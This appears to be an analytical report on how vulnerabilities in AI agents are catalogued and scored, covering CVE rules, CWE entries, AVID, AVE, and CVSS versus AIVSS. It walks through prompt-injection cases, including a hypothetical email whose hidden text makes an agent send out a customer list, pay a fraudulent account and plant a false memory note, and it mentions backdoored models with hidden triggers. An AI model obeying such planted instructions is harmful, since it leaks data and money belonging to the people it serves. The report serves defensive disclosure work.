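NVIDIA then asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case. If every language model is vulnerable to some prompt injection, an ID for one model gives an administrator little useful information.

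The practical argument is strong, but NVIDIA reads the definition too narrowly. It mentions violations of confidentiality, integrity and availability but leaves out the broader wording about behaviours that break a security policy. The rules also don't require a flaw to be unique to one product.

NVIDIA compares an attack on a model to blind SQL injection, in which the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that exposes it. The comparison helps show who is responsible, but it makes the application developer's job look easier than it is because, as David C points out, prompt injection has no proper fix, unlike SQL injection.

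NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. The poisoned weights are a specific file that users can identify and remove. The rules permit this exception because a CNA may treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. The programme does exclude general-purpose malicious code, but Palo Alto Networks went too far in suggesting that it excludes all malicious components.

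Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, argue that existing disclosure processes are "doomed to fail" for AI security. Nichols, the lead author of the workshop's plan, is a co-author. Several of their objections bear on CVE IDs:

- The same weaknesses affect nearly all models, so listing them one model at a time adds little.
- A developer may be unable to fix the flaw before the report becomes public, or ever.
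- Outsiders often can't reproduce an attack, because the model and its data are trade secrets.
- The cause may be in the training data, in weights reused from another company or in code, and it can be impossible to prove which.
- The effect depends on the use. A vision system that confuses red and green is far more dangerous in a car than at a supermarket checkout.

They expect agents to make these problems worse, because a report would also have to describe each agent's combination of models, tools and environment.

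Their alternative would collect more information and focus on what attackers have exploited. Companies would share harmful prompts in batches, called "disclosure datasets", to give developers time to prepare. If a model had to stay secret, the reporter would find the root cause and demonstrate it on a public model. An independent body would check the demonstration and hold the sensitive details.

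The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Neither wants a CVE for each model that is vulnerable to a well-known attack. Bieringer and colleagues also accept CVE as useful for ordinary flaws in AI software, and cite one related to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the CVE list leaves out once it covers the applications.

NVIDIA's strongest argument against the paper is that naming the application removes many of the obstacles to assigning a CVE ID. An application usually has one responsible supplier, who can often block the harm even if the model remains easy to manipulate. The paper's strongest counterargument is that this approach records only the part of the problem that CVE already handles well. The ID for EchoLeak identifies a repaired flaw in Copilot, but the supplier of another office assistant can't learn from it whether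 the same attack would work on their product.

| Case | NVIDIA's argument | The argument of *Mind the Gap* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Strong: Microsoft could repair Copilot | Partly right: outsiders can't inspect the repair or easily tell which other assistants are at risk |
| GitLab | Strong: administrators could install a fixed version | Weak: there was one supplier, with clear version numbers and a fix |
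| Strands Agents Tools | Strongest: ordinary code let a prompt bypass human consent | Weak: the flaw doesn't depend on one model's behaviour |
| Jailbreak of a bare model | Consistent, but leaves the failure without a shared record | Strongest: there may be no reliable fix, and the harm depends on the use |

The three real cases show that the existing process can work for agent products, so "doomed to fail" is too strong a claim about them. But CNAs accepted all three, so these cases can't show how many similar reports were refused. Keller mentions seven problems in ChatGPT, some of which could have leaked personal data, as the kind that typically get no CVE ID. He attributes this to the lack of a discrete, patchable defect, but OpenAI's general exclusion of server-side flaws could also explain it. EchoLeak might not have received an ID either if it had been in a hosted OpenAI product.

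NVIDIA's view is weakest when one model is much easier to attack than another. The prompt injection competition found such a difference, and a company could respond by switching models. A CVE ID expresses this difference poorly because a model either has one or doesn't. A benchmark score that users can compare across versions would probably be more useful.

Building AI vulnerability standards into CVE, as Palo Alto Networks proposes, would still require an answer for the jailbreak.

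### How many CVEs concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, AISec workshop, October 2025) gives an idea of what the CVE list already contains. It covers about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. A system of several AI agents sorted them using an actor-critic pattern, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it, and then matched the adversarial cases to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI.

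| Category | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: traditional vulnerabilities in AI software and components | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages. About two-thirds of the AI-related CVEs were traditional flaws, which is consistent with the working group's view. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, although there were still few for some kinds of attack in the NIST taxonomy.

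Small categories are sensitive to classification errors. If the system had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the category contains. Many CVE descriptions are also too short to show how an attack worked, and Maugeri recommends adding full advisories and other sources in future studies.

Suppliers that exclude jailbreaks or don't assign CVE IDs to flaws in hosted services keep these out of the data, so the low share of adversarial cases doesn't mean that attacks on AI are rare. The study also doesn't separate agents from other AI products, so it can't show how many agent vulnerabilities have CVE IDs.

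### Two weaknesses, before and after the model

Two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) are especially relevant to agents. One covers the text given to a model, and the other covers how a program uses the text the model produces.

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. According to the history that CIRCL reproduces, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. The entry also includes parts of two 2023 submissions on prompt injection.

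CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, appeared slightly earlier, in version 4.15 of the list. It applies when a product uses a generative model but fails to check properly that the model's output complies with the product's security, content or privacy policy. Cisco says the first AI-related entries let companies handle such weaknesses within their existing development and incident response processes.

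MailClerk has both weaknesses. Its program put the stranger's hidden paragraph into the prompt without effectively separating it from the employee's request, which fits CWE-1427. The program then emailed the customer list as the model instructed, without checking the recipient, which fits CWE-1426. The supplier may have only one vulnerability to report, but the record can cite both entries.

The choice of CWE can affect what other developers learn from a flaw. Amazon gave the Strands flaw only CWE-1427, which suggests a problem with the prompt. The flaw's description points at least as much to a consent check that the model's tool call could disable. A developer who reads only the CWE number might reword a prompt but still let the model disable a similar check.

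## Writing a record that others can use

After assigning an ID, the CNA has to write a record that other people can use. An administrator wants to know whether the flaw affects their agent, and a researcher may want to repeat the attack or check the fix. For conventional software, a product name, a range of versions and a short description are often enough. But whether an attack on the MailClerk flaw succeeds also depends on the model behind MailClerk, the tools it can use, and chance.

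### What a CVE record contains

A CVE record is written in JSON, a format that software can read. The CNA fills in the main part, which must include the product, a description, a reference and the type of flaw. It can also add a severity score, credits, and free-text notes on configurations, workarounds and fixes. Other authorised organisations can then add their own sections. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45409* (2026) is a copy of a record for a flaw in a Python library. CISA added a section to that record three days after it was published. CISA found no sign of exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack, and expected a partial technical impact.

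The NVD also labels each link in its copy of a record, for example as a patch or a supplier's advisory, and keeps a history of changes. NVD's *CVE-2026-33025* (2026) had four history entries three months after publication.

None of the standard fields covers an agent's setup. CVE-2026-13235, for instance, is a flaw in an AI module for the website software Drupal that let agents use some built-in actions without proper access checks. Drupal's *SA-CONTRIB-2026-055* (2026) gives three exact ranges of affected versions, but a site is at risk only if it exposes the affected tools to ordinary users and an attacker can communicate with the agent. Those conditions appear only in the advisory's text, so a scanner that compares version numbers would also flag safe sites. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, likewise uses free text to warn that an attack through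 an agent framework may go unnoticed in automated workflows.

### What an agent's record has to add

The product and the model need separate entries, because one version of MailClerk could run on several models. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) is a good example, listing both for the coding agents it tested, such as Claude Code 2.1.310 with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI 0.164.0 with GPT-6.1 Sol. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the details to an open text box. Developers told them they also need the version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

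The system prompt matters because a small change in wording can affect how the model treats outside text. A supplier that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. Two testers could then at least confirm that they used the same prompt.

A list of an agent's tools and permissions leaves out what the agent was supposed to do with them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes a record for weaknesses in one company's deployment of a coding agent. The record compares the agent's mandate (the effects its task authorises) with its effective authority (the effects it can cause). The employee asked MailClerk to draft answers, but MailClerk could also send them. That gap is the most useful thing for an administrator to know, because closing it doesn't require a better model.

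The record should also describe the agent's memory at the start of the test and list the actions that require a person's approval. An attack that relies on a note planted earlier in the agent's memory will fail on a fresh installation, and one that sends email may fail if someone has to approve each message.

Finally, the record should identify where the hostile text came from and who could have put it there. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends tracing that text through the agent's context, memory or tools to what the agent did. It also requires that the result violate an operational objective, which would exclude output that is merely odd or unwelcome.

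### Why the number of trials matters

Even conventional flaws are hard to reproduce from public reports. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities and could directly reproduce only 42. The main obstacles were incomplete reports and the difficulty of setting up the right environment. Both problems also apply to agents, and the same attack on an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

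Suppose the hidden email works on MailClerk 10% of the time. If the trials are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.9^n, which is 90% for one trial, 35% for ten and just under 5% for 29. The supplier therefore needs at least 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

| True success rate | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
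| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A supplier that tries the email once and closes the report as "could not reproduce" has learned almost nothing about whether the attack works. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack works 10% of the time and a 50% chance that it never works. One failure should lower the first probability only to about 47%, whereas 29 failures should lower it to about 4.5%.

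The record should give the number of trials as well as the percentage. Three successes in 30 trials is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. At the low end, the supplier would need about 140 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, instead of the 29 needed at 10%. The record should also state what the tester reset between trials, because a note left in memory by one trial could affect the next.

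A record should also include failures. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) presents an automated system that searches for weaknesses in agents and stores each finding with the condition it depends on and a falsifier, an observation that would count against the finding. In one entry, an agent accepts a claim of ownership instead of proof about a credential, and the falsifier is that the agent checks the ownership. The entry has eight supporting observations and none against. If those were independent trials, the claim might still hold only 69% of the time. Across all 117 findings, the system recorded 574 supporting observations and 85 against.

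### Hosted models that change without notice

A developer can change a hosted model's weights, or the filters around it, without changing its name. If a tester repeats an old attack and it fails, the model or its filters may have changed, the model's output may have varied by chance, or the tester may have set up the test differently.

If a record reports enough trials, readers can sometimes tell whether a change in an attack's success rate was luck. Suppose an attack worked in 12 of 40 trials in October and in none of 40 in December. If the success rate were still 30%, the chance of 40 straight failures would be less than one in a million, so something has almost certainly changed, though readers can't tell from the counts whether it was the model, a filter or the test. If the attack had instead worked once in ten trials and then never in ten, luck could easily explain the difference.

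Some developers offer dated versions of a model that are meant to stay fixed. The title of a 2025 report in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) names the model as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, while a 2026 title gives only gpt-5-nano. The dated name is much more useful, although the developer can still change filters outside the model or withdraw the old version. When there is no dated version, the tester can record the dates of the trials, the access channel and the full transcripts, which at least show what happened.

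Researchers often omit these details as well. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a review of methods for finding vulnerable code, notes that studies using hosted models may not fully specify the model version or the settings that control how it chooses words.

### Fifteen elements for AI software

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate AI vulnerability database with 15 fields per record. Most resemble those in CVE and the NVD, such as an ID, a description, affected products, a weakness type and a severity score. The main additions are details of the model, a root cause, and mitigations suited to AI, which might include retraining or changing the data.

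One completed record describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data helped train a model. It explains the cause well, which is that the service returns a detailed list of probabilities that reveals too much. But the record covers services from both Google and Amazon and gives their version as "2017", so a customer could not tell which release had the flaw.

The format was also a poor fit for agents from the start, because it has no fields for tools, memory, autonomy or the number of trials. Fazelnia and colleagues list the potential for unpredictable behaviour in AI systems among the challenges, but a supplier could follow their format and still omit the success rate. The root cause field would be worth keeping.

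### AVID and its reports

AVID separates two kinds of record. According to AVID's *Database*, a report describes one concrete occurrence with evidence, and a vulnerability describes a failure that recurs. Reports fall into four types:

- An issue rests on one example or a handful.
- An advisory draws on several incidents but has no measurements.
- A measurement includes data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that passes a threshold or statistical test.

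This separation suits agents because reports with different results can support one vulnerability entry. One tester could report that the hidden email worked on MailClerk in 3 of 30 trials, and another could report a different rate on a different model. AVID's *Auxiliary Classes*, part of its older documentation, has a field for metrics and separate fields for an AI system's developer and deployer. It apparently has no fields for tools, memory or approval settings, so these would have to go in the description.

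The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, maintains the AVID database, which began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) still found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. The alliance then rebuilt the database in early 2026 for general-purpose AI, including agents. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports and planned a release every week or two. By 23 March, the numbering of 2026 reports had reached 709, with some gaps.

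That number overstates how much people have discovered. Many of the reports come from garak, an automated scanner for language models, and each of its tests gets a separate report. One scan of the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 produced almost 90 reports. At least 93 other reports repeat existing CVEs, including more than 30 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But AVID also accepts jailbreaks of bare models, which the CVE list mostly leaves out.

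The larger problem is that AVID has stopped adding vulnerability entries. Majumdar explains that the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability, which is a fair reason for caution. But without new entries to group hundreds of reports by recurring failure, readers have to work out which reports describe the same problem.

### Whether AVE is a CVE for agents

Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) comes from Bawbel, which makes a security scanner for agent components such as MCP servers and skill files (instructions an agent loads for a particular job). AVE had 45 records on 14 May 2026, and Bawbel's *AVE* listed 48 two weeks later. Its online repository had only 15 commits (saved sets of changes) at that point. Bawbel decides which records to accept and has promised to hand the standard to a neutral body if enough people adopt it.

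Chak's *We Built the CVE Database for AI Agents* calls AVE "CVE for agentic AI". If that description is accurate, an administrator should be able to use an AVE record to decide whether a particular product needs an update. AVE-2026-00002, for example, "Tool Poisoning via Description Manipulation", describes a kind of attack that could affect any number of MCP servers, so it can't identify which versions of one server are vulnerable or which version fixes the problem. Bawbel's *AVE Specification* requires a list of affected platforms, but it has no fields for product version, model or number of trials.

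The MailClerk flaw would not fit neatly into one record either. It resembles at least two, one for goal hijacking and one for hidden instructions, and neither would name MailClerk. AVE is closer to CWE or ATLAS than to CVE, and its records include ATLAS technique numbers. It adds signs that a scanner can search for, advice on removing the problem, and a severity score for each attack class under AIVSS, a scoring system for agents.

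Bawbel's case against CVE is partly mistaken. The specification says that CVE requires exact reproduction and a patched version from the supplier, but the CNA rules require neither for an ID. Chak, in *Why we built AVE*, also complains that three CVE IDs for MCP flaws don't show the class of attack. The flaw type in a CVE record can give some idea of the class, although a CWE entry may be too general to help someone search a skill file.

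AVE could still be useful as a set of stable names for scanner findings. "Tool poisoning" and "tool description injection" can mean the same thing, and a shared number avoids the confusion. AVE's value would then depend on how accurately scanners match real files to the records. Chak's account of scanning 100 MCP servers gives examples of suspicious text but no count of vulnerable servers. Chak also says AVE isn't meant to replace CVE, which is more defensible than the slogan.

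| | Fazelnia and colleagues | AVID | AVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a record describes | A vulnerability in an AI model or product | One occurrence, or a recurring failure | A class of attack |
| Model and version | Yes | Names the affected system; detail varies | No |
| Tools, memory and autonomy | No fields | Apparently no separate fields | Only as factors in the severity score |
| Success rate | No field | Can go under metrics | No field |
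| Size in 2026 | A proposal with one worked example | Report numbers up to 709 in March | 48 records in May |
| Maintainer | None named; university researchers proposed it | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Bawbel |

### The case against another catalogue

Every new catalogue creates more work for people who report flaws and people who build security tools. In addition to AVID and AVE, there are two more lists: CVE-AI's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* presents one for openly available models, and MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database* presents one for public models. A company's scanner would have to search all of them and detect when two entries describe the same flaw.

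Longpre and colleagues found this fragmentation in the 12 systems they surveyed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories, and researchers often had to enter much the same information several times. Copied records can also become outdated. If AVID imports a CVE record and the CNA later corrects the affected versions, AVID's readers may still see the old ones.

Bieringer and colleagues would answer that forcing AI flaws into existing lists loses too much information, and AVID's jailbreak reports support this view. Separate catalogues can also share data. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Databases* includes AVID in a larger commercial collection. FLARE-AI, a reporting system built by Longpre and colleagues, lets a researcher send one form to several developers and databases. The form has only six required fields, with up to 30 for researchers willing to give more detail.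 Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The objection is strongest where a flaw already qualifies for a CVE ID. A second ID for MailClerk would add little, and the missing details could go in the existing record. CISA already adds its own sections to CVE records, and an organisation with AI expertise could do the same, listing the model, permissions and trial results without changing the CNA's text. A separate catalogue makes more sense for failures that CVE excludes, as long as it links to CVE records instead of copying them.

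### A completed record

The record below describes the MailClerk flaw. All its details are invented, including the model, Heron 3. The last column shows how much of this information would have to go in free text in a CVE record today.

| Field | Entry | Place in a CVE record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | CVE-2026-00000 (placeholder) | Own field |
| Product and versions | MailClerk 4.0 and 4.1 | Own field |
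| Description | An outsider can obtain private files by hiding instructions in an email that MailClerk reads | Own field |
| Weaknesses | CWE-1427 and CWE-1426 | Own field |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1: 7.5, counting no user action | Own field |
| Model | Heron 3, dated version 2026-10-14, through the developer's programming interface | Free text |
| System instructions | MailClerk's standard prompt for version 4.1; hash available from the supplier | Free text |
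| Tools and permissions | Read mail, open shared files, send mail to any address | Free text |
| Mandate | Draft answers to unread mail | Free text |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each trial | Free text |
| Autonomy | MailClerk sends mail without asking the employee | Free text |
| Source of hostile text | White text below the signature of an email; the sender needs no account | Free text |
| Success rate | 3 of 30 trials on 9 November 2026 (10%; 95% interval 2% to 27%), using the same email in a fresh conversation each time | Free text |
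| Other models tested | Heron 2: 0 of 30, so the rate could still be as high as 10% | Free text |
| Evidence against the flaw | No success in about 140 trials with the same setup | Free text |
| Workaround | Withdraw MailClerk's permission to send mail | Free text |
| Fix | Version 4.2 holds mail to unknown addresses until the employee approves it | Free text, with the fixed version in its own field |
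| Test of the fix | The model tried to send the list in 7 of 60 trials, and the program held all 7 messages | Free text |
| Remaining risk | The employee may approve a message without reading it | Free text |
| Reference | The supplier's advisory, with transcripts of all trials | Own field |

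## Scoring severity when the vulnerable product can act

MailClerk's flaw has a recorded severity of 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. Administrators with hundreds of flaws to fix use these scores to decide where to start, so the score should reflect what an attacker can do with the product. A hidden instruction might only make a chatbot give a wrong answer, while an agent that reads the same text could pay a false invoice. OWASP has proposed a separate scoring system for agents because it thinks CVSS alone misses much of that difference. CVSS 4.0, a newer version, can reflect more of it than OWASP's supporters suggest.

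### How CVSS 4.0 builds a score

Suppliers normally publish a base score, which describes the flaw itself. It assumes reasonable worst-case harm across different deployments, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS. Threat metrics adjust the score for known exploitation, and environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's setup. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also describes supplemental metrics, such as how well a system recovers, which don't change the score.

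Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the 11 base metrics. Five concern exploitability: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges it requires, and whether a user must take part. The other six cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning other systems the attack harms.

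Scorers can use the subsequent-system metrics to account for an agent's reach. If a hijacked agent makes a payment, they can score the damage to the payment system separately from the damage to the agent. The user interaction metric has a middle value, Passive, for attacks that a person triggers through ordinary use, such as when an employee asks an agent to go through the morning's mail.

CVSS 3.1 puts a weight for each metric into a formula. Version 4.0 instead sorts the metrics into six classes, as the source code of Debian's *CVSS::v4* shows, and gives each class a level from 0 (most severe) to at most 2. The six levels form a six-digit code, and FIRST's table lists a score for each code. The software then subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe than the worst one with that code.

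### What AIVSS adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security vendor Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. OWASP treats these features as amplifiers of the technical flaw, so the sum determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the agent "uses up":

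- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

### One injection in two products

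Suppose a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to send back recent correspondence, pay money into a new bank account, and save a note to use that account in future. Two employees receive the email, and each only asks an AI system for help with the message. One uses a chatbot that can answer questions about the open email but has no tools. The other uses an agent with long-term memory that can read and send mail and pay invoices without approval.

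| CVSS 4.0 metric | Chatbot | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None | None |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | Passive | Passive |
| Vulnerable system: confidentiality | None | High: the attacker can extract its memory |
| Vulnerable system: integrity | Low: it gives a misleading answer | High: the false note stays in its memory |
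| Vulnerable system: availability | None | None |
| Subsequent systems: confidentiality | None | High: the attacker obtains the mailbox |
| Subsequent systems: integrity | None | High: the agent makes a false payment |
| Subsequent systems: availability | None | None |

The classes, in order, are exploitability, complexity, harm to the vulnerable system, harm to subsequent systems, exploitation, and how far the harm affects security properties that matter to the user. The chatbot's code is 102201, which scores 5.3, or Medium. The agent's code is 100100, which scores 9.4. The software subtracts just under 0.1 because the attack does not affect availability, so the final score is 9.3, or Critical.

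For AIVSS, the assessor also needs the ten factors. The second column gives a short version of OWASP's description of a full point.

| Factor | What earns 1 | Chatbot | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Broad information drives its decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
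| Non-determinism | Highly variable output, weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles as it runs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or run code it writes | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.0 | 7.0 |

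With a working demonstration and no mitigations, the rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Chatbot | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS base score | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Distance to 10 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Uplift | 4.7 × 0.30 × 0.97 = 1.37 | 0.7 × 0.70 × 0.97 = 0.48 |
| AIVSS | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.8 (Critical) |

AIVSS adds almost three times as many points to the chatbot's score as to the agent's, because the chatbot's low CVSS score leaves more room for an increase. This narrows the difference between the two products from 4.0 points to 3.1, and neither changes severity band. In this example, CVSS 4.0 expresses the difference between an injection in a simple chatbot and one in a capable agent better than AIVSS does, although Chak, who maintains the AVE catalogue, claims that CVSS can't express it.

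### Whether AIVSS counts the same harm twice

The scoring can count the same capability twice. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an agent is connected to a company's internal development tools. The CVSS vector already rates the harm to subsequent systems as High because of those connections. The assessor then gives full points for tools and for multi-agent interaction, partly because of the same connections. The double counting has little effect on the final score here, since the CVSS score of 9.4 leaves only 0.6 to add.

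In another example, an agent shuts down a city's water supply, but the CVSS vector records no harm to any subsequent system. The agent's link to the water infrastructure appears only in the factors. Counting the water system as a subsequent system would raise the score from Medium to High before anyone rated a factor. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach, but its own examples follow that advice inconsistently.

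Inflation at the low end is a bigger problem. OWASP describes an online assistant with no relevant tools that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers. This scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1, or High, under AIVSS. Across the ten examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, while AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose these cases to illustrate serious risks, so high scores are expected. But an administrator choosing among them learns less from the AIVSS band than from the CVSS band.

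OWASP says a large uplift shows that the deployment is the main problem, and that restricting the agent will help more than patching it. This is good advice for many agents, but an administrator could get it from the factor ratings without combining them into a score.

Non-determinism is also an odd amplifier, because an injection that works one time in ten is less useful to an attacker than one that always works, yet the variable agent gets the higher rating. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "risk floor", but strong mitigation would lower the payment agent's score from 9.8 to 6.5, below its CVSS score of 9.3. With that mitigation factor, no flaw can score above 6.7.

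### Whether raters agree, and whether anyone has validated the scores

Raters could differ on self-modification, for example. OWASP gives the steered assistant a full point because it "updates its own goal state", though the rubric reserves that point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. A stricter rater would give it 0, which would lower the assistant's severity score from 7.1 (High) to 6.3 (Medium).

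In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used the stricter reading. They scored 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and used eight raters to test whether independent experts would reproduce the severity bands. But they used AIVSS 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, so agreement on those bands would be poor evidence about version 0.8.

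The change of formula can raise a threat's rating from Medium to Critical. One of the threats, the reuse of a payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0, which give 6.3 in version 0.5 and 9.3 in version 0.8. Chak's explanation of AVE cites version 0.8 but prints the averaging formula, which would give the payment agent in the earlier example 7.9 instead of 9.8. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without its version and formula.

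The study also contains a good argument for agent-specific factors. A single agent can reuse the authorisation for only one purchase at a time, whereas several agents can use it at once. Aviv and colleagues gave both cases the same CVSS score and raised only the multi-agent factor for several agents, which moved the AIVSS score from 6.3 to 6.7. The CVSS base metrics have no obvious place for this extra danger.

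No published study appears to have tested version 0.8 against actual attacks or losses. OWASP calls the 0.67 value for strong mitigation provisional and says it needs calibration with data from real deployments.

Research on the older systems gives AIVSS some support. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems and found little variation between types of attack. They concluded that the existing metrics are inadequate for such attacks. Another explanation for the small variation is that a jailbreak or prompt injection has no definite impact until someone specifies the product. The chatbot and the agent, for example, received very different CVSS scores for the same text.

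Language models helped with the assessments, so the method depends heavily on how the models score. At the July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models may do better rating each CVSS metric against defined criteria than producing a total directly. The same approach would make sense for the ten AIVSS factors, because a person could check each rating.

### Using the environmental metrics instead

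A firm can already adjust a CVSS score to fit its own agent. Suppose it lets the payment agent read mail and draft replies, but not send anything or make payments. An attacker can no longer obtain data or move money, but can still plant a false note in the agent's memory. When the firm enters these changes in the environmental metrics, the score falls from 9.3 to 7.1. If the firm also turns off long-term memory, the attacker can only cause a misleading answer, and the score falls to 5.3, the same as the chatbot's.

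FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends this kind of adjustment. But the firm has to make it itself, because NVD analysts provide only base metrics and can't know whether a particular customer lets its agent pay invoices.

CVSS's environmental metrics would capture most of what makes one deployment more dangerous than another, with fewer arbitrary numbers than AIVSS. Neither system has a field for an attack's measured success rate, and CVSS has no direct way to record that nobody can trace the agent's decisions. Both facts can go in the record's free text, so they don't require a new total score.

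### Two scores for EchoLeak

CVSS scores for agents have their own problems. For example, sources give different scores for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a primary score of 7.5, apparently from the NVD.

| CVSS 3.1 metric | Score of 9.3 | Score of 7.5 |
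| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Changed: harm extends beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |

The two scores have the same values for the other five metrics. Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference, and integrity for 0.7. The disagreement over scope is probably about whether the emails and files Copilot can read are part of Copilot. Microsoft runs both, but an employee might reasonably think of the assistant and the company's files as separate systems.

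Version 4.0 replaces scope with the subsequent-system metrics, so scorers still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If only confidentiality is at stake, EchoLeak would score 8.7 if the scorer treats Copilot and the files as one system, or 9.2 if the scorer treats them as separate systems and counts a high loss in each. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, developers of the wiki software XWiki discuss the same difficulty for an ordinary web application. The difficulty is more common with agents because much of their value comes from access to other systems. A supplier could reduce disagreements over scores by stating in the record which systems it counted as part of the product.

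Microsoft and the NVD sometimes disagree on CVSS metric values. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) compares 320 values, apparently eight from each of 40 records, and finds that 263 (82.2%) matched.

### An action instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in a recommended action. In CISA's version, an organisation answers four questions:

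1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there a public demonstration?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
3. Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable product?
4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission or people's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four results. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving managers and fixing it sooner, and Act means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

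The EchoLeak record lists no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and partial technical impact. Those answers lead to Track for an organisation where the effect on the mission is low or medium, and Attend where it is high. For the payment agent, active attacks and total control would lead to Act if the effect on the mission were medium or high.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals (2025)* found almost no agreement beyond chance between CVSS and SSVC, with values of Cohen's kappa close to 0 (1 would be perfect agreement). SSVC results also agreed only weakly with each other when the researchers changed the answer to the fourth question. SSVC is supposed to give different organisations different answers, so this weak agreement is not the serious fault it would be in a universal severity score.

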